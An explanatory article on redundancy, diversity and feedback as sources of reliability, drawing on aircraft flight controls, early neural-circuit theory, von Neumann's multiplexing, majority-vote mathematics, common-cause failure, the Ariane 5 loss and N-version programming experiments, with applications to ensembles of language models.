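# Redundancy, diversity and feedback as sources of stability in AI systems

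## What are redundancy, diversity and feedback, and what does each protect against?

Redundancy, diversity and negative feedback are three ways to keep a system working when something goes wrong. Redundancy means having more parts than the task needs, so the system still works when some fail. Diversity means doing the same job with parts of different design or origin, so a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. Negative feedback means measuring the gap between a system's output and a target value, called the set point, and acting to shrink it. Engineers build all three into aircraft, and biologists find them in cells. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use versions of them when they take a vote among several models, place one safeguard behind another, or correct models by measuring their errors.

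### An airliner's flight controls

In an Airbus, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A wrong signal could destroy the aircraft, so regulators want any catastrophic combination of failures to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how the company's engineers try to meet that figure with a design that uses redundancy, diversity and feedback.

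The A340-600 has redundant computers for controlling pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. There are four, and any one of them is enough. The spares stay powered during flight, so another takes over almost at once if the active computer stops. Three computers would have met the safety target, but Airbus added a fourth so that an airline could still take off with one out of order.

A spare is of little use if nothing detects the fault. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, separates parts that go dead from parts that keep running and give wrong output, such as an altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. A dead part is easy to notice. To catch a wrong one, the Boeing 777 compares several: its computers read three radio altimeters and use the middle value, so a single wild reading drops out. Airbus splits each computer into a command channel and a monitoring channel with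 different software, and the computer disconnects itself when the two diverge significantly. (Wrong output is the more relevant case for AI, since a language model that makes a mistake usually goes on producing fluent text.)

Copies built to the same design share any error in it. Engineers call such an error a design fault, as opposed to wear or chance damage in one part, and adding more copies doesn't protect against it. Airbus therefore uses two types of flight control computer, primary and secondary. On the A380, the two types have different processors, and their engineers used different specifications and code-generation tools. The secondary type also does less, which Traverse and colleagues think makes it more robust.

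They report two flights on which diversity helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers of one type shut down because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the heat it was specified for. On an A340, an odd failure in a single component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers. Two incidents, reported by the manufacturer from a fleet with more than 40 million flight hours, can't establish how often diversity helps, but they show that common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason, happens to real redundant computers. In both cases a chance event started the trouble, and it affected the whole group because the computers shared a weakness.

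Diversity also needs upkeep. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, two teams choosing components independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree in advance to choose different ones.

Feedback keeps the aircraft on its flight path. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the computers compare the response with what the pilot asked for and move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If a gust lifts the nose, the computers can correct the measured error without identifying its cause. Krakauer's *Robustness in Biological Systems* lists the standard parts of such a loop as a plant (the thing under control), a sensor that measures its output, and a controller that generates its input. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured output affects the next input. Without that link, it is an open loop.

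The feedback loop depends on accurate sensors, so it needs redundancy too. The Airbus carries three units that supply air data and inertial measurements. If only one is still working, the computers check it against independent sources such as an accelerometer. If none is, they switch to a simple control law under which the surfaces follow the stick much as they do on a conventional aircraft, and the pilot makes the corrections.

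The three principles answer different disturbances:

| Disturbance | Redundancy | Diversity | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance damage to one part | Strong: a spare takes over | Strong, if the other design can do the whole job | Partial: the loop can make up for a weakened part |
| Design fault | None: every copy has it | Useful where the designs do not share the fault | Partial: it corrects errors the sensor picks up, but not a wrong sensor or set point |
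| Changing environment | Weak: copies react alike | Useful if one design suits the new conditions | Strong, within the reach of sensors and controls |

Redundancy protects only weakly against some problems. *Degeneracy* (2009), a paper on robustness in biology, describes identical spares as protection against a very specific type of variation, in which a part fails or demand for what it produces goes up.

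### Stability and robustness

Stability is the tendency of a system to return to its intended behaviour after a disturbance. Robustness is a broader idea that means keeping a named function under a named range of disturbances. *Metabolic Syndrome and Robustness Tradeoffs* (Kitano, Oda et al., 2004) defines it as the active maintenance of a specific function despite external and internal perturbations, and uses the autopilot as an example. A system can be robust without returning to its intended behaviour. An Airbus that has lost its air-data units does not return to normal operation, but it can still fly, so it is robust to that loss if flying is the function.

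The definition needs both names because nothing is robust in general. A modern airliner copes well with rough air, but Kitano and colleagues point out that it is extremely fragile to a complete power failure or a software bug, weaknesses that older aircraft did not have. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) uses a toy to show how protective machinery can add new kinds of failure. A motorised Lego vehicle with sensors and a controller can avoid obstacles, while one without the controller merely rolls along. But a small bug in an otherwise intact controller could make the vehicle steer towards obstacles, which the simpler toy could never do.

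### Older lists of the same ideas

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who helped invent the mathematical model of the neuron, listed kinds of stability at a symposium in 1957. *The Stability of Biological Systems* begins with thresholds. A part that either fires or stays silent is unaffected by any disturbance too small to reach its threshold. The second kind is feedback, as in a servo motor.

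The third kind, ultrastability, came from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. An ultrastable system keeps changing its internal connections until it performs correctly, so it can recover even if its first responses were wrong. An ordinary feedback loop can't rewire itself, so if its connections are the wrong way round, it goes on making every error worse. Ashby built a machine in the 1940s, the homeostat, to demonstrate ultrastability. Its four units acted on one another through feedback, and when a unit went outside its limits, a switch changed that unit's connections at random. The switching continued until the group settled. An ultrastable system therefore has two loops, a fast one that corrects the output and a slow one that changes how the fast one is connected.

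McCulloch found a fourth kind of redundancy, which he called redundancy of potential command, in the reticular formation, a net of neurons in the core of the brainstem. The net receives information from all over the body, and whichever part of it has enough of the crucial information commits the muscles to action. Control passes from place to place, so no single site has to be in control.

The last kind answers a question from the mathematician John von Neumann: how can a person drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of the neurons, and still think, speak and walk? Spare neurons are no answer, because the whiskey reaches the spares as well. McCulloch's answer was logical stability. He looked for circuits that give the same output for the same input even though every threshold has shifted in the same direction and each neuron now computes something else. A small example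 has two neurons that both receive inputs A and B, and a third that reads those two:

| | Before | After every threshold drops one step |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | fires if A and B both fire | fires if either fires |
| Neuron 2 | never fires | fires if A and B both fire |
| Neuron 3 | fires if neuron 1 and neuron 2 are both silent | fires unless neuron 1 and neuron 2 both fire |
| Whole circuit | fires unless A and B both fire | fires unless A and B both fire |

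The circuit behaves as before even though all three neurons have changed their behaviour. This is possible because many different combinations of neurons produce the same result. A neuron with two inputs can compute 16 logical functions, so three neurons allow 16³ = 4,096 combinations, but the circuit as a whole can compute only 16 functions. By McCulloch's count, about one in sixteen randomly assembled circuits of this shape is logically stable. Neurons 1 and 2 must differ for the circuit's behaviour to stay the same, which makes this an early example of diversity protecting a system against a disturbance that affects all its parts at once.

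Hiroaki Kitano, a founder of systems biology, arrived at a similar list from engineering. Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, names system control (chiefly feedback), redundancy, structural stability, and modularity, which means insulating subsystems so that a failure in one does not spread. In 2004 Kitano changed the list to system control, alternative mechanisms, modularity and decoupling. Decoupling means keeping low-level variation from reaching higher-level functions. Biologists still use nearly the same headings. For example, *Design principles of ciliary signaling*, a review of the hair-like projections on cells, sorts their sources of robustness into redundancy, modularity, decoupling and system control. Krakauer adds purging, the opposite of redundancy, in which the body kills a damaged cell instead of compensating for it, much as the Airbus computer disconnects itself.

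Feedback and some form of redundancy appear in all of these lists. Thresholds and decoupling are closely related, since both stop small disturbances from spreading. Diversity never gets its own heading. It is included under "redundancy" or "alternative mechanisms", where a reader can easily confuse a second copy with a second design. That confusion does limited harm in biology, because two living parts are rarely identical, but it matters more in software, where copies are identical and easy to make.

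### Neural networks, language models and sampling

Current AI models are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from parameters that a program fits to data rather than from rules that people write by hand. Most are neural networks, whose units are based on McCulloch's idealised neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Most of the parameters are weights, and a large network has billions of them.

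Training sets the values of a network's weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training is itself a feedback loop, with the error measurement serving as its sensor.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a score z to every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

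qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process is called sampling. Raising the temperature, T, gives less likely tokens a better chance of being drawn. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches 1.

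Training usually stops before the public uses the model. The developer then runs many copies with the same parameters, so if two users ask the same question and get different answers, it is mainly because the model samples its answers at random.

### Chance faults and design faults in a learned system

Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 gives probability 0.9 to the right answer, 408, and 0.1 to 418. On average, one run in ten will be wrong, which is a chance fault with failure probability p = 0.1. Asking again will probably give the right answer, and a low temperature nearly removes the error. Hardware can also produce chance faults, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in one server's memory without affecting the other servers.

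Now suppose the training text often repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". Nine runs in ten are wrong on every server, because every copy has the same parameters. This is a design fault, although the model learned it from the training text and nobody intended it. By the same arithmetic as before, the remedies now backfire. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the error rate to about 99 per cent.

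The distinction between chance faults and design faults is less sharp in a language model than in an aircraft. The one-in-ten slip on the sum also comes from the parameters, and better training might have removed it. In practice, the way to tell them apart is to have the same model answer the same question again, since a design fault keeps coming back while a chance fault comes and goes. The distinction is even less clear in long answers, because each token depends on the ones before it. One unlucky draw near the start can make the whole chain of reasoning go wrong, and the result may look like a design fault until someone runs the model again.

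Parameters that were correct can become wrong when the world changes. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. A model trained only on text from 2021 will still answer Nur-Sultan, and so will every copy of it, so adding copies does not help. A model trained on newer data might help, and so would checking a current source, which provides a new measurement of the world.

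In a May 2026 talk, *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) sketched several roles for AI in the cockpit, including a "virtual co-pilot" that would detect an incapacitated pilot and keep the aircraft safe until landing. The notes on that role include the entry "Vote?". Whether a vote among copies of a single model would help depends on the kind of fault. The other copies can outvote one that makes an occasional error, but if the model has learned to misread a certain runway marking, every copy will vote for the same wrong reading.

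## How can unreliable parts make a reliable whole?

Voting can make a group more reliable than any of its members, but only if the members seldom fail together. Suppose three copies of a part each give a yes-or-no answer, and a device called a voter outputs the majority answer. Each copy is wrong with probability p. Assume for now that the failures are independent, so one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails.

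### Two out of three

The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, or if all three do. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third copy works is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. Adding these gives:

failure rate of the vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.0003. Parts that each fail once in a hundred tries make a group that fails about once in 3,400. The benefit shrinks as the parts get worse, and then reverses:

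| One copy wrong (p) | Vote of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |

The vote's failure rate minus p is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. Voting therefore makes failure more likely when p exceeds one half, because the wrong answer is then the usual one and usually wins the majority.

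Both cases can occur in the same language model. Suppose a model gets 17 × 24 wrong in one run out of ten. If it answered three times and took the majority answer, it would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the same model repeats the Great Wall myth in nine runs out of ten, taking the majority would raise its error rate on that question from 90 per cent to 97 per cent.

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general version in 1785. His jury theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the majority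 is wrong 35 per cent of the time in a group of three, 25 per cent in a group of eleven and about 2 per cent in a group of 101. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near each voter's own chance of being right as the group grows. If that chance is 60 per cent, the share in a large group will almost never fall below half, but if it is 40 per cent, the majority will almost always be wrong.

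### The voter can fail too

So far the voter has been perfect. Let ε be the probability that it reports the opposite of what it should. The output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the system's failure probability is 0.0013, mostly from the voter's own failures. With ε = 0.01, it rises to 0.0103, slightly worse than using one copy and no voter. A voter is only worth having if it is much more reliable than the parts whose outputs it compares, which in hardware usually means it must be much simpler.

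In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) studied triple redundancy for computers that nobody can repair while they are running, such as those in spacecraft. They gave each trio of modules three voters instead of one, with each voter feeding one copy of the next module. If one voter fails, it corrupts the input to only one of the three copies, and the next vote corrects the error.

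They also asked how large the voted parts should be. Their example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which it does with a probability of only about 0.37. Making three copies of the whole machine and voting on the result would lower that probability to 0.31, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. Dividing the machine into 60 modules and voting on three copies of each would raise it to 0.95, because each module is very likely to work.

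The 0.95 figure assumes perfect voters. If the voting circuits for each module work with probability 0.999, the machine needs 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original hardware to reach 0.95. Dividing the machine further raises reliability until about 1,000 modules, where it peaks at 0.988 and the voters take up as much hardware as the modules. Beyond that, the extra voters cause more failures than they prevent.

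### Von Neumann's bundles

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every component, including the voters, were faulty. Its components are gates, which take a few yes-or-no signals and produce one. Each gate flips its output with probability ε, independently of everything else.

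In a long computation these errors accumulate. One of von Neumann's examples is a simple memory that holds a signal by sending it round a loop. Its chance of being right falls towards one half, and after s steps its margin above one half has been multiplied by (1 − 2ε)ˢ. If the gate fails once in 200 operations (ε = 0.005), the memory is right only about 57 per cent of the time after 200 steps. Eventually its content is unrelated to the original signal.

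Voting can hold the errors down, but the last gate remains a problem. If a single gate produces the final output, the machine can't be more reliable than that gate. Von Neumann's solution, which he called multiplexing, was to carry every signal on a bundle of N lines from start to finish. It works as follows:

1. The bundle as a whole carries the message. If at least 93 per cent of its lines are active, it means yes, and if at most 7 per cent are, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
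2. An executive stage does the computing. N copies of a gate work side by side, each taking one line from each input bundle. This stage can increase the share of wrong lines. If 5 per cent of the lines are wrong in each of two bundles, the errors mostly land on different gates, so nearly 10 per cent of the output lines may be wrong.
3. A restoring stage cleans up the bundle. It splits every line into three, shuffles the lines, and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a fraction a of the lines is wrong, each majority gate receives a wrong majority with probability 3a² − 2a³. That reduces 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, before the gates add errors of their own.

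The formula in the third step is the two-out-of-three vote again. The restoring stage pushes the bundle towards whichever extreme is closer, without access to the right answer, so it has to act before too many lines have gone wrong. Von Neumann compared this stage to the amplifiers that engineers put between the working stages of an electrical circuit.

The shuffle matters because the three copies of a line are identical, so a majority gate that received all three could not correct an error in them. Loops are a particular danger because an error can travel back to the gate that made it and stay in the machine indefinitely. Von Neumann suggested a fixed rearrangement of the lines that might keep the errors mixed well enough, but he did not prove that it would.

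The scheme works very well with enough lines. For gates that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated that an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines would malfunction about 3 times in 100. With 5,000 lines the figure is a few times in a million, and with 10,000 it is a few times in ten billion. But the scheme needs an enormous number of parts. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, and the construction uses about three gates for every line. Von Neumann thought this impractical for the machines of the time, though perhaps not for a nervous system. The output is also still a bundle, so whatever finally reads it must be reliable, or the problem of the last gate returns.

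### Why the noise must stay below a threshold

No bundle is large enough if the gates are too noisy, because restoration has to remove errors at least as fast as the gates add them. A long chain of majority gates shows where this fails. Each gate takes its three inputs from separate copies of the stage before, so the formula for a faulty voter applies at every stage, with the output error of one stage as the p of the next. Starting from perfect inputs, the error rates are:

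| Gate noise (ε) | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.1 the error settles below one half, but at ε = 0.2 it climbs to one half, where the output is no better than a coin toss. The threshold is ε = 1/6. A signal only slightly better than a coin toss has an error rate of ½ − d for some small d. A perfect majority of three increases that margin from d to about 1.5d, and the gate's own noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The margin can grow only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means ε must be less than 1/6.

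Von Neumann's full proof requires much more reliable gates, with ε below 0.0073. This limit applies to triplicated circuits; the limit for the bundle scheme is 0.0107. The limit is stricter because the circuit needs gates that compute as well as gates that vote. A majority gate used as a voter has three inputs that should agree, so one wrong input does no harm. But a gate that computes may have inputs that are supposed to differ, and then one wrong input can change the result. In the worst case, the error probabilities of its inputs add up. The proof alternates voting with computing and requires that the error not grow over each pair of steps. It also triples the number of gates at every step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates.

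Von Neumann recognised that the figure of 0.0073 came from his method of proof. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the exact limit for three-input gates is 1/6, at least in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Below that error rate, enough layers of voting between the computing steps preserve the signal. At or above it, no three-input gate preserves a signal better than a majority gate, and information about an input fades as it passes through many gates, as at least one input of a many-input function must.

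The 1/6 limit is less generous than it looks, because "reliable" here means only that the output beats a coin toss by some fixed margin, and just below 1/6 that margin is very thin. The construction also assumes that every gate fails with exactly the stated probability. Under the more realistic assumption that gates fail at most that often, Hajek and Weller could cite a guarantee only up to about 0.084. Gates with more inputs can tolerate more noise. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact limit for any odd number of inputs, which is about 0.233 for five.

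### Failures with a shared cause

All these results depend on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann wrote that it would be more realistic to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but he used the simpler assumption in his calculations.

Parts that don't influence one another may still not be independent. Jurors who vote in secret can all believe the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence, concepts, methods, and conditions such as noise or heat among the causes that votes can share. Shared causes usually make errors more likely to coincide, and experimenters have also seen errors coincide in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task.

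The simplest way to include a common cause is to suppose that a fraction c of each part's failures strikes all the parts at once, while the rest remain independent. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls this the beta-factor model and notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, suggests it for calculating how often a safety system will fail when needed. Take the earlier vote with p = 0.01, and let c = 0.1:

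- Common failures occur at a rate of cp = 0.001, and the vote can't correct them.
- Each part also fails independently at a rate of (1 − c)p = 0.009. Putting that into the voting formula gives about 0.00024.
- The total is about 0.00124, four times the independent figure of 0.0003.

Only one failure in ten has a shared cause (c = 0.1), yet those failures account for about 80 per cent of the group's failure rate. Adding copies hardly helps, because no number of them can bring the rate below 0.001. Going from three parts to five would cut it from 0.0003 to 0.00001 if failures were independent, but with c = 0.1 it falls only from 0.00124 to 0.00101. Better parts don't restore the lost advantage either, if c stays the same. When each part's failure probability is p = 0.001, the vote fails about 34 times as often as the independent formula predicts.

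A single fraction is a crude description, since a shared cause may disable only two of four parts. Nuclear risk analysts treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk. They mostly use models with several parameters, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. One of these, the alpha factor model, has a separate fraction for failures that disable one part, two parts, three parts and so on.

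Common causes of error also limit how accurate a very large vote can be. Suppose 90 per cent of questions are ordinary, and each voter gets them wrong one time in ten. The other 10 per cent are misleading, and each voter gets them wrong eight times in ten. On any given question the voters err independently. As the group grows, its error rate approaches 10 per cent, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on every misleading question. Each voter is right 83 per cent of the time overall, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't guarantee near-perfect answers from a large group here, because the misleading questions tend to make voters wrong together.

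Dietrich (2008) argued that this difficulty with the theorem is general, and that its two premises are never justified together. Across all questions, the voters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. Their errors may be independent once the common causes are held fixed, but then most voters are likely to be wrong in some circumstances.

### Correlation and the effective number of votes

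The error correlation, ρ, measures how far two parts fail on the same cases beyond what chance predicts. If they fail at rates p₁ and p₂, then

rate at which both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate for independent parts, which is 0.0001 for two parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint rate to 0.00109, almost eleven times as high. When failures are this rare, ρ is nearly equal to the common-cause fraction c.

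When parts differ in quality, ρ can be modest even if their failures overlap completely. Suppose one part fails 1 per cent of the time and another fails 10 per cent of the time, including every time the first one fails. The second part then provides no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.3.

For a panel of k voters, ρ also determines how much information the votes carry. Suppose all the voters have the same error rate p and every pair has the same correlation. In an independent panel of n voters, the share of wrong votes varies from case to case with variance p(1 − p)/n. In the correlated panel the variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

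n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine voters with a correlation of ρ = 0.25 are equivalent to three independent ones. Ninety-nine are equivalent to about 3.9, and no panel with that correlation can reach four, because the formula approaches 1/ρ from below as the number of voters, k, grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to panels of AI judges and found that nine judges were equivalent to two independent ones.

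### When every member is wrong

Instead of counting votes, a system might try to work out which member to trust on each question. This approach is also limited by the all-wrong rate w, the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Any rule that picks a member's answer must be wrong on those cases, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − w.

This proof covers majority votes, weighted votes, and routers, which send each question to the model they expect to do best. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that only an oracle that finds a correct member whenever there is one would reach the ceiling. The bound also limits how much a group can improve on its best member. If the best member is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and w is 4 per cent, choosing among the answers can gain at most 6 percentage points. A method that writes a new answer from pieces of the old ones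 can exceed the bound, since it might produce an answer that no member gave.

With two members, w is just the joint failure rate, so ρ and the two error rates determine it. With three or more they don't, even if ρ is known for every pair. Take three voters who are each wrong half the time. Toss a coin to decide whether the first is wrong, and another for the second. Then make the third voter right or wrong so that the total number of errors is always even. Any two of the voters are independent, and the same is true if the total is always odd. But the groups as a whole behave very differently:

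| Pattern of errors | All-wrong rate (w) | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors always even | 0 | 3/4 |
| All three voters independent | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Number of errors always odd | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every row ρ is 0 and the effective number of votes is three. When the number of errors is always even, at least one member is always right, but two of the three are wrong three times out of four, so the majority vote is wrong that often. With a low w, a good method of choosing among the members' answers could therefore succeed even where the majority vote does poorly.

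In large groups, w, the share of questions that all members get wrong, depends heavily on whether some questions defeat everyone. Suppose 2 per cent of questions do, and each member errs independently on 10 per cent of the rest. The correlation between any two members' errors is then about 0.15, and w falls towards 2 per cent, but no lower, as the group grows. Chen compares this pattern with a standard statistical model that has the same error rates and pairwise correlations, but in which shared difficulty varies smoothly from one question to the next. That model predicts that w will keep falling towards zero as members join, so it is increasingly misleading for larger groups. The dependable way to find w is to give every member the same questions, grade the answers, and count how often they are all wrong.

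## Do independently designed versions fail independently?

Identical copies of a program share every design fault, so on those faults their error correlation ρ is 1. Programs that separate teams write for the same task should have a lower ρ. Engineers have been measuring how much lower since the 1980s, and in 2026 two research groups repeated the measurement on programs written by AI models.

### A backup with the same fault

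The first Ariane 5 rocket to fly broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Two inertial reference units measured its orientation and movement, one active and the other running as a spare. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the units had identical hardware and software, and that the same error stopped both.

Ariane 5's software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number was too large to convert and the active unit shut itself down. The main computer could not switch to the spare, because the spare had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The computer then read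 the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an old Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They believed the others, including this one, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against the new rocket's trajectory.

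Shutting a unit down at the first sign of error makes sense if the cause is a broken component, since the spare is probably healthy. Here it shut down two units that had nothing physically wrong with them, and a third identical unit would not have saved the rocket. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures, and recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct. The European Space Agency promised in its official statement, *Ariane 501* (1996), to switch off the calculation after lift-off and to stop faults from shutting down the processor.

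Copies can help with some software faults if they are not all in the same state when the fault is triggered. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The pair survived 82 per cent of failures caused by software, because many of the faults appeared only in particular memory states that the other machine did not share. Ariane's two units, however, were measuring the same flight, and no small difference between them could have prevented the overflow.

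### N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the 1970s as a remedy for design faults. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. The method's fundamental conjecture, as Avizienis called it, was that programs written independently would be unlikely to produce similar errors at the same time.

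Based on that conjecture, some advocates argued that each version would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its flaps and slats, and Swedish State Railways had a signalling system that turned its lights red if two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

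Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, about 3,000 miles apart, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that another team had found while using it.

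Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common faults. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

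Some coincident failures would occur by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If version i fails at rate pᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all versions. The chance that exactly one fails is the sum, over all versions i, of pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) for every other version j. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. For these programs, that comes to about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. They observed ten times as many, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so they rejected independence.

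Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistakes. Several conditions required the programs to compare angles, but four programmers compared the cosines instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

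### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the programmers were students working without a prescribed method, that 200 tests were too few and that the task was too small. Their own six-version study had found few identical faults, and they took this as evidence that a rigorous process can produce versions that fail independently.

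In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had also used students and small programs, and that the failure rates the critics had published were much worse than their own. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

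The argument about identical faults mattered most, because a voter compares outputs. Two programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. The critics had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly, later did so with 20 new programs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent.

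Mark Joseph, another critic, made the better point that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the wrong outputs agree. If they differ, the voter at least detects a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has failed too. That is true for an aircraft in flight, but a railway can stop its trains by turning the signals red.

Their task may also have exaggerated the effect. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes "error masking", which can make failures coincide even when the underlying errors are independent. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition can affect the output only when all the others are false. Since every version receives the same inputs, their separate mistakes show up at the same moments. If the other conditions are all false on one input in ten, coincident failures will be ten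 times as common as the independent formula predicts. The launch task is full of "any of these" logic, and Bishop considers it something of a worst case. However, the NASA task offered little scope for masking, and its versions still failed together.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and voting still helped in their data. Three versions voting together failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of the three versions by a factor of more than 30.

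### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why coincident failures are to be expected even when the teams have no contact at all. Imagine every version that programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of those versions that fail on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. If two versions are picked at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

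rate at which both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the mean failure probability. Under this model, the actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Coincident failures are therefore at least as common as independence predicts, and they match the prediction only if every input is equally difficult, which is true of few real tasks.

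Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.005, so if failures were independent, two randomly chosen versions would fail together at a rate of 0.000025. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. Taking a majority vote of three versions doesn't help, because on the hard inputs the majority is wrong half the time, just as a single version is, and the overall failure rate stays at 0.005.

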